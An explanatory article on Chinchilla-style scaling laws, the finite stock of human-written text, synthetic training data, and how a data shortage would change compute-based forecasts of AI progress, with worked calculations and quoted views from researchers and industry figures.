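# Synthetic data and the supply of human text in forecasts of AI progress

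## Training data, scaling laws and synthetic data

A large language model is a neural network that learns mostly from text written by people. The supply of such text grows slowly, while the computing power that developers spend on training has grown very fast. This mismatch complicates AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. A shortage of text could delay that date if progress depends on training models on ever more of it, but may not if AI systems can write useful training text themselves. In either case, forecasters need to know how much text developers can use with a given amount of computing power. The standard answer comes from scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's performance from its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it.

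### Tokens, loss and compute

Before a model reads text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are short strings from a fixed vocabulary. A token is roughly three quarters of an English word, though this varies somewhat between tokenizers. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) puts a token at 0.8 words, or about four bytes of plain text.

Pretraining is the first stage of training. At each position in a very large body of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters (the numerical weights that make up the network) to raise the probability of the actual next token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct token in text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better. A loss of 1.69 means that the geometric mean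 of these probabilities is about 18%. Some authors call the loss log-perplexity.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a training run uses. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out the usual way of estimating it. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to change the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again. The total is therefore about 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

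C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens comes to about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Many forecasts go a step further and multiply training compute by gains in the efficiency of training methods. They call the product effective compute and use it as their measure of progress.

### The Chinchilla law

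With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. The compute-optimal split between model size and training text is the one that gives the lowest loss.

Kaplan and colleagues, mainly at OpenAI, concluded in 2020 that most of any new compute should go into bigger models. They estimated that the best model size grew with compute (C) as C^0.73 and the amount of data only as C^0.27, so ten times the compute called for a model about five times as large but less than twice as much text. Developers followed this approach. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

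Two years later a DeepMind team reached a different answer. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split in three ways: by tracing the lowest loss that any training curve reached at each level of compute, by training models of many sizes at nine fixed budgets and finding the bottom of each curve, and by fitting one formula to all the final losses. That formula is the Chinchilla law, after the model they built to test their results:

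L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because human text is never fully predictable. A/N^0.34 is the extra loss that comes from the model having only N parameters. B/D^0.28 is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. Doubling the data shrinks the data term by about 18%, and multiplying the data by ten roughly halves it.

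For Gopher, the formula gives a model-size term of 0.05 and a data term of 0.25, so most of its avoidable loss came from too little text. A larger model trained on the same text would not have reduced the data term. Chinchilla used about the same compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the tokens (1.4 trillion). Its terms are 0.08 and 0.16, which lowers the predicted loss only from 1.99 to 1.94, but it scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60%. With all three of its methods, the team estimated that model size and data should grow in about equal proportion.

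Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the 2020 study's different result to its learning-rate schedule, which sets how quickly training steps shrink towards the end of a run. The earlier team had used one schedule length for every run, which made short training look worse than it was. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) offers a better explanation, based on how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embedding parameters, the table that turns tokens into numbers, and many of their models were so small that this table made up a large part of the whole. When Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla study with the 2020 counting method and model sizes, they got an exponent for model size of 0.74 to 0.78, close to the 0.73 found in 2020. The schedule made little difference in their own training runs, though the models were tiny, with fewer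 than 5 million parameters.

The scaling-law constants that DeepMind published in 2022 have been superseded. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) read 240 data points off one of the original plots and fitted the formula again. They got E = 1.82, A = 482 and B = 2,085, with exponents of 0.35 for model size and 0.37 for data. The DeepMind team had rounded its published exponents, and one of its lead authors later confirmed that its fitting software had stopped before finding the best values. The error is large for forecasting, because the original constants imply an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, while the refit gives about 20. Chinchilla itself was trained at the lower ratio, and DeepMind's other two methods, which did not use the formula, had given similar results.

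### Twenty tokens per parameter

The rule of thumb follows from the form of the law. At the best split, shifting a little compute from parameters to tokens does not lower the loss, so αA/N^α = βB/D^β, where α and β are the two exponents. If the exponents are equal, the optimal ratio of D to N is the same at every scale. They do seem to be nearly equal. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue on theoretical grounds that both are one third, and note that the two estimates of the data exponent, 0.28 and 0.37, lie on either side of that value.

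Substituting D = 20N into C = 6ND gives C = 0.3 × D², so D is the square root of C/0.3. A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore needs about 18 trillion tokens for a model of 0.9 trillion parameters, and a run of 10^28 FLOP needs about 180 trillion tokens. This is ten times as much text for a hundred times the compute. Under the 2020 exponents, the same increase in compute would have required only three and a half times as much text, and few people would have worried about running out.

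| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens, at 20 per parameter | Tokens, from the refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8 × 10^23 (Chinchilla) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| 10^25 | 290 billion | 5.8 trillion | 5.3 trillion |
| 10^26 | 910 billion | 18 trillion | 16 trillion |
| 10^27 | 2.9 trillion | 58 trillion | 50 trillion |
| 10^28 | 9.1 trillion | 183 trillion | 155 trillion |

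The token count in the bottom row is already a substantial part of the stock of human text, which is the estimated number of usable tokens that people have written. Villalobos and colleagues put this stock at around 400 trillion tokens for the indexed web. The data wall is the point at which running out of new human text holds back further scaling.

The Chinchilla ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter holds up well on the original data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the parameter counts in the 2022 study were ambiguous by up to 15%, but that the fit gave about 20 under each reading. It is less certain that the ratio carries over to other data and to much larger runs. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, found that the Chinchilla law mispredicts loss when model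 size and data are far out of balance, because it adds a separate term for each and so assumes that they do not interact. The study's own formula raises the sum of the two terms to a further fitted power, which cuts the error by a factor of 1.5 to 3 when predicting runs outside the fitted range. At the compute of frontier models, the best ratios under the two formulas differ by up to a factor of 100. However, the test runs were all more than a thousand times smaller than 10^26 FLOP, so the result is more a reason for caution about extrapolating the ratio than evidence for a specific new one.

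Token counts also depend on the tokenizer. One that packs more text into each token produces fewer tokens from the same text, so *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) recommends holding bytes per parameter constant when a developer switches tokenizers. The figures in the table above are best treated as order-of-magnitude estimates, and the square-root growth matters most for a forecast.

### Overtraining and epochs

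Developers often deliberately depart from the compute-optimal split. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio of 20 minimises loss for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so it can be worthwhile to train one on far more text than the ratio suggests, a practice called overtraining.

Training on more data than the Chinchilla ratio has become the norm among models whose weights anyone can download. A table from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives 214 tokens per parameter for Meta's Llama 3-70B and 554 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. Larger models have lower ratios, with Llama 3.1-405B at 39. Some newer designs, known as mixture-of-experts models, use only a fraction of the network to process each token, so the compute formula counts only the parameters in use. Kimi K2,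 from the Chinese company Moonshot, was trained on 16 tokens per parameter in total but 484 per active parameter. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio of data to active parameters had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and by August 2025 it was about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio for recent models.

Overtraining makes any data shortage arrive sooner, though by less than those ratios suggest. With a fixed compute budget, training on more tokens per parameter means using fewer parameters, so the total number of tokens grows only as the square root of the ratio. A run of 10^26 FLOP at 400 tokens per parameter would use about 82 trillion tokens, four and a half times the compute-optimal amount.

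Those tokens need not all be different. An epoch is one full pass over a training dataset, so a model trained for several epochs sees the same text several times. Chinchilla went through its Wikipedia articles 3.4 times but through only 13% of its computer code. However, the experiments behind the Chinchilla law used less than one epoch, so D in the formula stands for fresh text, and the law doesn't cover how much repeated text helps. Liu and Gore think the loss falls mainly because of the number of training steps, and that the amount of unique text matters less once it is varied enough. If they are right, a shortage of new text would hurt less than the formula implies.

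### Kinds of synthetic data

Synthetic data is training data produced by an AI system instead of by people. The term covers several quite different kinds of data, and much of the disagreement about whether synthetic data can replace human text arises because people have different kinds in mind. It helps to ask where the information in each kind comes from.

In rewriting, a model takes the facts in an existing document and restates them in another form, and the new version goes into the training set. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model rewrite ordinary web pages either in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) divides such a pipeline into the prompt, the generator model, the source documents and the other data in the mix, each of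 which a developer can vary separately. Rewriting also takes compute. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) counts 2 FLOP per rewriter parameter for each token the rewriter reads and another 2 for each token it writes. A rewriter as large as the model in training therefore adds two thirds to the compute used for each rewritten token, while one a tenth of the size adds about 7%.

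To generate text from scratch, a developer gives a model a topic, an audience and a format, and the model writes from what it learned in training, without a source document. Microsoft generated 20 billion tokens of textbook-style text on 20,000 chosen topics to train its small model Phi-1.5, according to *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026). *BeyondWeb* (2025), by the data company DatologyAI, warns that such text inherits the gaps and errors of the model that wrote it, and that training on it risks model collapse, the loss of quality and variety when developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier models.

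To produce checked solutions, a developer has a model write many answers to a problem and keeps only those that pass a test. The test can add information the model did not reliably know about which of its answers are right. How much it adds depends on the test. Running code or verifying a proof with a program is a reliable check, whereas *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) filters a model's solutions to mathematics, science and coding questions without using the reference answers supplied with the questions. Some methods use a logic solver to generate mathematical problems together with solutions that a program can verify.

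A model's own attempts during reinforcement learning are the kind of synthetic data least like ordinary text. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the model tries a task, a program or grader decides whether the result is right, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The task, its tools and its grader make up a training environment. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) applies this method to formal mathematics. A solver model makes several attempts at each problem, and Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, marks each one right or wrong. For problems that remain unsolved, a second model writes easier related problems for the solver to practise on. Unlike a fixed dataset of checked solutions, which any model can train on later, these attempts come fresh from the model being trained. Failures can be as useful as successes, and the supply depends on having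 enough good tasks and the compute to try them. The Chinchilla law does not cover this kind of training, since its D counts tokens of text to predict, so a forecaster who expects reinforcement learning to drive progress needs another way to estimate its returns.

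## How a shortage of text would change a forecast

Forecasters who work from compute usually project effective compute year by year and find the date when it reaches the level associated with some capability. This calculation leaves out text, but it relies on a relation between compute and capability from years when developers could always find more text to go with more compute. If the supply of text stops growing, each additional unit of compute lowers the loss by less than it would with more text, and the capability arrives later than forecast or never.

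How many years this adds depends on how fast compute grows. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 4 to 6).

### A worked example

The following calculation is an illustration of the mechanism, not a prediction. Suppose that developers can use 300 trillion tokens and no more. This is the central estimate of Villalobos and colleagues for public human text, and it already allows for quality and for some repetition. A convenient set of constants for the Chinchilla law comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), a study of training on limited text:

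L = 1.87 + 521/N^0.353 + 1,488/D^0.353

This fit holds the two exponents equal, which keeps the best ratio of tokens to parameters at 19.6 whatever the compute.

At that ratio, a model trained on 300 trillion tokens has 15.3 trillion parameters, and training it takes 6 × 15.3 trillion × 300 trillion, or about 2.75 × 10^28 FLOP. Villalobos and colleagues estimate the limit for compute-optimal training at 5 × 10^28 FLOP, less than twice as high. At the cap, the model-size and data terms are each 0.0117, so the loss is 0.0233 above its floor of 1.87.

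With unlimited text, a developer who had m times as much compute would enlarge both the model and the dataset by √m, and each term would shrink by a factor of m^(0.353/2). With text capped, a developer who has k times as much compute can enlarge only the model. The model-size term then shrinks by a factor of k^0.353 and the data term stays where it is. Setting the two losses equal gives the amount of compute that would have had the same effect without the cap:

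m = (2 / (1 + k^(−0.353)))^(2/0.353)

For ten times the compute, k^(−0.353) is 0.444, so the fraction is 1.385. Raising it to the power 5.67 gives 6.3. Ten times the compute therefore has the same effect as 6.3 times would have had with enough text, and a hundred times has the same effect as 18 times would have had. However large k becomes, m cannot exceed 2^5.67, or about 51. Villalobos and colleagues found a similar ceiling, equivalent to about two more orders of magnitude of compute, in a toy model with the same stock.

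| Compute, relative to the run that reaches the cap | Loss above the floor | Equivalent compute with unlimited text | Years after the cap, at 5× a year | Years to the same loss with unlimited text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0233 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.0169 | 6.3 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 0.0140 | 18 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.0127 | 32 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| Unlimited | 0.0117 | 51 | never | 2.4 |

The delay is small at first and then grows quickly. A level of loss that would be reached in one year without the cap takes 1.2 years with it, and a level that would be reached in two years takes 3.5. Levels that would otherwise take more than 2.4 years are never reached this way. The shortage therefore barely affects a forecast that some capability will arrive soon after text runs out, but a forecast that it will arrive three years later has to take the shortage into account.

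These results hold up fairly well under other constants. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues puts the cap at 3.9 × 10^28 FLOP, after which 10 times, 100 times and unlimited compute are equivalent to about 6, 19 and 56 times. The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 put the cap at only 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP, but give similar figures of 6, 18 and 50. The choice of constants moves the start of the shortage by a factor of 15 in compute, or 1.7 years, but hardly changes the gains after that point, because they depend only on the exponents. However, the constants have to match the ratio of tokens to parameters. Combining the 2022 constants with a cap at 20 tokens per parameter gives just 3, 5 and 8, because under those constants a model trained at that ratio is already badly short of text.

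The lower rows of the table are less reliable. At 100 times the compute of the capped run, the model would have 1.5 quadrillion parameters and only 0.2 tokens for each. Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter out of their main fit because the formula described them badly. Some of those runs had losses up to 70% higher than others with similar compute. According to *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), when the amount of distinct text is fixed, a larger model increasingly overfits, meaning that it learns details of its training text that do not carry over to new text. In the paper's formula, the best model size therefore stops growing at a finite value, however much compute is available. If that is right, making the model bigger would stop helping sooner than the Chinchilla law implies.

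Extrapolation adds further error. The capped run uses nearly 50,000 times as much compute as Chinchilla, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the law's predictions got worse the further the predicted runs were from the runs used to fit it.

### What more text is worth in years

Compute-optimal training needs text in proportion to the square root of compute. The compute at which text runs out therefore grows with the square of the stock, and doubling the usable text postpones the limit by a factor of 4 in compute. That would be exactly one year if compute grew fourfold a year. At the current rate it is about ten months. More generally, if usable text increases by a factor r and compute grows by a factor g each year, the postponement in years is

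2 × log(r) / log(g)

The factor of 4 changes little under other estimates. Hoffmann and colleagues' three methods gave exponents of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.54 for how data grows with compute, so doubling the text corresponds to between 3.6 and 4 times the compute.

The rule gives a quick way to judge how much the uncertainty about the stock of text matters. Villalobos and colleagues' 90% confidence interval for the stock runs from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. This tenfold range in text corresponds to a hundredfold range in compute, from 3 × 10^27 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP in the worked example. Compute growing 5-fold a year would take 2.9 years to cross that range.

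Uncertainty about the best ratio of tokens to parameters has half as much effect. Besiroglu and colleagues' fit is consistent with 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for runs of 10^26 FLOP or more. The compute limit is inversely proportional to this ratio, not to its square, so a tenfold range corresponds to a difference of about 1.4 years.

| Growth of training compute | A doubling of usable text | A tenfold increase in usable text | Time from 5 × 10^26 FLOP to the cap |
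|---|---|---|---|
| 6× a year | 9 months | 2.6 years | 2.2 years |
| 5× a year | 10 months | 2.9 years | 2.5 years |
| 4× a year | 12 months | 3.3 years | 2.9 years |
| 2.5× a year | 18 months | 5.0 years | 4.4 years |

The last column starts from Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a model released in 2025 and the largest run in that dataset. The bottom row is there because the 5-fold trend may not last. Part of that growth comes from longer training runs, whose duration has grown about 1.4-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and on current trends developers will reach that length around 2027. Leading laboratories have also been taking a growing share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI points out that once they hold most of them, their compute can grow only about as fast as total chip production. The computing power of chips sold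 each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Slower growth in compute makes the shortage begin later, and it also makes any given amount of extra text delay the shortage for longer.

### What the example leaves out

**Better algorithms** that make each FLOP go further have the same effect as more compute. In the example, they raise k, but the data term still limits m to 51. Algorithms that let a model learn more from each token raise that limit by lowering the data term. Cutting the term by a tenth would be worth as much as having 35% more text, which would postpone the limit by four or five months. A forecaster who multiplies compute by a single figure for efficiency therefore has to decide how much of the efficiency gain reduces the need for text. The usual measure of effective compute doesn't separate the two kinds of gain.

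D also doesn't account for data quality, since it counts every token alike. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work on DeepSeek's models that found the best ratio of tokens to parameters is lower for higher-quality text. If better filtering halved the ratio without discarding much of the stock, the compute limit would double and be reached about five months later. But heavy filtering would also shrink the stock, and losing 30% of the tokens would cancel the gain.

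A larger omission is everything that happens after pretraining. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering), the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. Part of that gap may exist because developers put less effort into non-reasoning models once reasoning models were available. Even so, a forecaster who attributes all recent progress to pretraining will overstate how much a shortage of text would slow progress.

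Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling-law study and now chief science officer of Anthropic, has published figures that bear directly on this. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan writes that pretraining loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives the numbers, which use Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index:

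| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss but scored only 10 points above GPT-4o. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, also had nearly the same loss, while their scores rose from 130 to 140. A forecast that predicted loss from the amount of text, and ability from loss, would have missed most of these gains.

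Even within pretraining, it is uncertain how a lower loss translates into ability. In the worked example, unlimited compute lowers the loss by only another 0.0117 after the cap, and nobody knows whether that amount is trivial. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* warns that the floor of the loss is unknown and that, close to it, smaller improvements should correspond to larger leaps in ability. On the company's own code, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI had no way to tell beforehand that this would happen at that level. Existing fits cannot locate the floor precisely enough to help. Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate of the floor, E, has a standard error of 0.03, which is more than the distance between E and the loss at the cap. This error cancels out when comparing amounts of compute, so it doesn't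 affect the table, but it matters when inferring abilities from a predicted loss.

### Binding limits and higher costs

The effect of a text shortage on a timeline depends heavily on whether developers can get around it with an affordable amount of money or compute. If they can, and doing so takes c times as much compute for the same result, every later milestone is delayed by the same log(c)/log(5) years at current growth. If they can't, the shortage is a binding constraint, and the delay grows with each milestone, as in the worked example, until the remaining ones are out of reach.

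It is doubtful that rewritten text is as good as new text and that developers can make it without limit. If both were true, the extra compute needed for rewriting would cause only a short delay. A developer who trained only on rewritten text would fall less than four months behind with a rewriter as large as the model in training, and about two weeks behind with one a tenth of the size.

Some methods multiply the usable text by a fixed amount, which delays the limit but doesn't remove it. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) trained models of 0.4 to 2 billion parameters on a tenth of their compute-optimal text. Their rewriting method, which targets what the model has not yet learned, yielded 3.4 to 5.2 times as many effective tokens as plain repetition. If that multiplier carried over to frontier models, it would delay the limit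 by 1.5 to 2 years under the doubling rule. Only a method whose yield keeps growing as developers spend more would replace the limit with a continuing expense.

Researchers also use "data-bound" in two senses that a forecaster should keep apart. For Yu and Xiong, training is data-bound as soon as the available text falls below the compute-optimal amount. In the worked example, this happens at 2.75 × 10^28 FLOP. With 100 times more compute, the available text is a tenth of the compute-optimal amount, the same proportion as in their experiments. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) uses a stricter definition. With the amount of fresh text fixed, training remains compute-bound as long as additional tokens that are not fresh still lower the loss, and becomes data-bound when only fresh text would help. Developers could therefore be data-bound in the looser sense for years while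 using extra compute to work around the shortage. If they were data-bound in the stricter sense, they would be at a real limit for a model of that size, although a larger model might still do better.

Instead of training a single bigger model, developers can also use extra compute for ensembling, which means training several models on the same text and combining their predictions. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026), a recipe that included ensembling lowered the loss by more than 0.15 compared with earlier advice for limited data, and the gains grew with compute. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) describes similar benefits from strong regularisation, the use of penalties that discourage a model from memorising its training text. Both papers show that compute can partly replace text, but their samples of 100 million tokens are three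 million times smaller than the stock in the example, so they don't establish the rate at which it would do so at the frontier.

Developers who overtrain can respond to a shortage of text more easily. At 400 tokens per parameter, a developer uses up 300 trillion tokens at about 1.35 × 10^27 FLOP, on a model of 0.75 trillion parameters. The developer can then keep the text fixed and enlarge the model to the compute-optimal size of about 15 trillion parameters, which takes 20 times as much compute, or almost two years of growth in compute. Loss falls substantially as the model grows. The larger model costs about 20 times as much to run for each token, which may be a serious commercial problem but is not a data wall. Developers can also spend more on text. Villalobos and colleagues note that laboratories spend far less on sourcing data than on compute, and expect this to reverse if data becomes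 the bottleneck.

Finally, a limit on text matters only if developers reach it before something else stops them or they find a better use for their compute. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. The cap in the worked example is at least 275 times higher, a gap that would take about three and a half years to close at the current rate of growth. Compute-optimal training at 10^26 FLOP needs about 6% of the assumed stock of text, although heavy overtraining could raise that to more than a quarter. If chips, power or money hold training runs below about 10^28 FLOP, compute-optimal training may never exhaust the text, and adding a separate delay for data would count the slowdown twice.

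## Three views on whether data will limit AI progress

The worked example assumes that developers can train a model only on what people have written, and many people in the field reject that assumption. Public argument about it began in 2022, within months of the Chinchilla paper. Some think scaling will slow once developers have used up the finite supply of human text. Others think models can make the data they need. Since reasoning models appeared in late 2024, more people have come to think that the scarce input is good tasks for models to practise on. Several of the people quoted below have held more than one of these views.

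### Human text is finite

In July 2022 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist published *chinchilla's wild implications*, which used the new Chinchilla scaling law to argue that the leading models of the time, such as Gopher, were limited by their amount of training text rather than their number of parameters. nostalgebraist then tried to find out how much more text was available. Published descriptions of training sets were too vague to tell, but it seemed possible that developers were already running out of general text, and there was far less text in specialised fields such as computer code.

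Under the constants available in 2022, even an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have had a predicted loss of 1.941, slightly worse than Chinchilla's 1.937, so no amount of compute could have made up for the missing text. However, as Epoch AI later pointed out, the post relied on the badly fitted values that Hoffmann and colleagues had published. Under the corrected values, a model of about two trillion parameters trained on the same 300 billion tokens would match Chinchilla, using five to seven times the compute. The post was still right that text was the input in short supply in 2022.

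"There is a serious bottleneck here," said Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote Epoch AI's study of the stock of text, in June 2024 (O'Brien 2024, *The AI gold rush is hitting a ‘bottleneck’ that could spell disaster*). Developers who run short of data can no longer scale up their models efficiently, and Besiroglu thought that scaling had probably been the most important way of improving models. The study found that training datasets were growing about 2.5-fold a year and compute about 4-fold. A feature in Nature that December reported that usable text on the internet was growing by less than 10% a year.

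The best argument for this view is the large gap between the growth rates, because it means the conclusion doesn't depend much on the size of the stock. Pablo Villalobos, the study's lead author, told Nature that even ten times as much data would add only around three years of scaling, which agrees with the doubling rule in the previous section. The predicted date has been less stable. In 2022 Epoch AI predicted that developers would have used all high-quality text by 2024, and two years later it moved the date to 2028.

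Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early believer in scaling, gave the best-known statement of this view at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2024. He said that pretraining as people knew it "will unquestionably end", as quoted in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*. He argued that compute keeps growing through better hardware, better algorithms and larger clusters, but data does not, because "we have but one internet". He called data the fossil fuel of AI and said the field had reached "peak data".

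The comparison with oil is imperfect because training on a web page does not use it up. The Decoder suggested that Sutskever was probably thinking of the knowledge in the data, which copying does not increase. Sutskever also did not predict that progress would stop, so forecasters who cite "peak data" as a reason to expect AI to stall go well beyond the talk. According to a news report reposted by Low (2024), Sutskever believed that existing data could still take AI further, and a summary of the talk by Clark (2024) lists agents, synthetic data and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 as attempts to move beyond pretraining.

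Both Epoch AI researchers have also looked to sources of progress other than text. Villalobos told Nature that models able to think by themselves and interact with the real world would probably advance the state of the art. Besiroglu left Epoch AI in 2025 and co-founded Mechanize, a company that builds training environments.

### Models can make the data they need

Logan Zoellner quickly replied to nostalgebraist in a comment on *A Data limited future* (Hobson, 2022), doubting that data would limit the arrival of general AI. Zoellner wrote that people learn from far less data than Chinchilla did, that video and other media had barely been used, and that self-play, in which a system practises against itself, could supply unlimited data.

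This view's catchphrase, the "synthetic data event horizon", comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who used it at an investment conference in May 2023. Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe worried that models were already training on roughly all of the internet's text, which could not grow another hundredfold. Altman answered that this should be all right once developers got over the event horizon, the point at which a model is smart enough to make good synthetic data. According to AssemblyAI's transcript, he conceded that the naive plan of scaling up on internet text would run out and that developers would need new techniques.

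The phrase implies a threshold past which model-written text is good enough to improve the next model, rather than mostly passing on the mistakes of the model that wrote it. Altman did not say where the threshold was or how anyone would recognise it. That same month he told a London audience that "soon all data will be synthetic data", according to a report reposted by Today in the Markets. He was less enthusiastic a year later. The Decoder's *Sam Altman says OpenAI has enough data to train the next generation* reports that in 2024 he said OpenAI had enough data for the model after GPT-4, and that quality mattered more than whether a person or a machine had written the text. O'Brien quotes him as saying at the same event that it would be "very strange" if the best way to train a model were to generate a quadrillion tokens and feed them back in. A quadrillion tokens is more than three times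 the stock of human text assumed in the worked example.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, expected synthetic data to matter a great deal but thought a runaway loop unlikely. In an April 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Mark Zuckerberg*), he said he thought it quite possible that much of what people call training would become inference, meaning running a finished model, to generate data for the next one. Patel asked whether anyone with enough compute could then make Meta's freely available models arbitrarily smarter. Zuckerberg doubted it. He thought a model could improve within the limits of its architecture, but one with 8 billion parameters would not catch up with the best models of several hundred billion, and chips and energy would also impose limits.

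Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had discussed the same problem with Patel in the 2023 interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*. When Patel asked what would explain a plateau short of human-level AI, Amodei listed a lack of data among the practical possibilities and agreed that, on a naive view, developers were not far from running out. "My guess is that this will not be a blocker," Amodei said, because the world has many sources of data and developers have many ways to generate more, but he declined to go into details. Outsiders could not check this judgement. Amodei could see unpublished results, but he was also building a company on the assumption that scaling would continue.

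According to secondhand accounts, Amodei estimated a chance of about 10% that a shortage of data stops scaling. In another interview, transcribed by The Singju Post, he gave a broader estimate of a 20 or 25% chance that models would stop getting better at some point in the next two years, without tying it to data.

Some people accept the premise of the first view but hold the second. In January 2025, Elon Musk said that human knowledge "has been exhausted in AI training" and recommended synthetic data as the remedy (Rogelberg 2025).

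In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most developed argument. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he acknowledged that the data wall could stall progress, but still called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, "strikingly plausible" by 2027. He saw room for improvement because models read inefficiently. In pretraining, a model races through a textbook, whereas a student reads a few pages, thinks about them, discusses them with friends and works through the exercises until the material makes sense. Aschenbrenner expected synthetic data, self-play and reinforcement learning to help models learn more like the student and get much more out of the same book. Because the necessary methods would be trade secrets, he also expected different laboratories' results to diverge.

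### Checking, compute and self-play

These expectations rest on the fact that checking an answer is often easier than finding it, which lets developers use compute to produce training data. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in a hundred attempts. If a program can pick out the correct solution, the developer has a worked example that the model could not have produced reliably. Training on many such examples raises the model's success rate, so the next batch takes fewer attempts and harder problems come within reach.

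The check has to be very good, however. Let p be the share of attempts that are right and f the share of wrong attempts that pass the check. If every right answer passes, the share of accepted answers that are right is

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

If a check accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, about 99% of the answers it accepts are right when the model gets half its attempts right. When the model gets only one attempt in a hundred right, about half the accepted answers are wrong. To reach 99% again, the check would have to accept only one wrong answer in ten thousand. A check that works well on problems the model can mostly solve may therefore fail on harder ones, from which the model has the most to learn.

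In board games the check makes no mistakes, because the rules determine who has won. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned Go from records of human games and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaZero, used no human games. It started with random moves, played against itself, and shifted towards moves that led to wins. Its opponent was always about as strong as it was, so the games stayed at a useful level of difficulty. AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours of training, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. These systems are the main precedent for the second view because they surpassed the best human players using data they had generated themselves.

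Synthetic data has also worked outside games. Nature describes AlphaGeometry, a system that learned to solve geometry problems from 100 million synthetic examples without human demonstrations. The specialists Nature consulted agreed that synthetic data seems to work well in areas with firm rules, such as chess, mathematics and programming.

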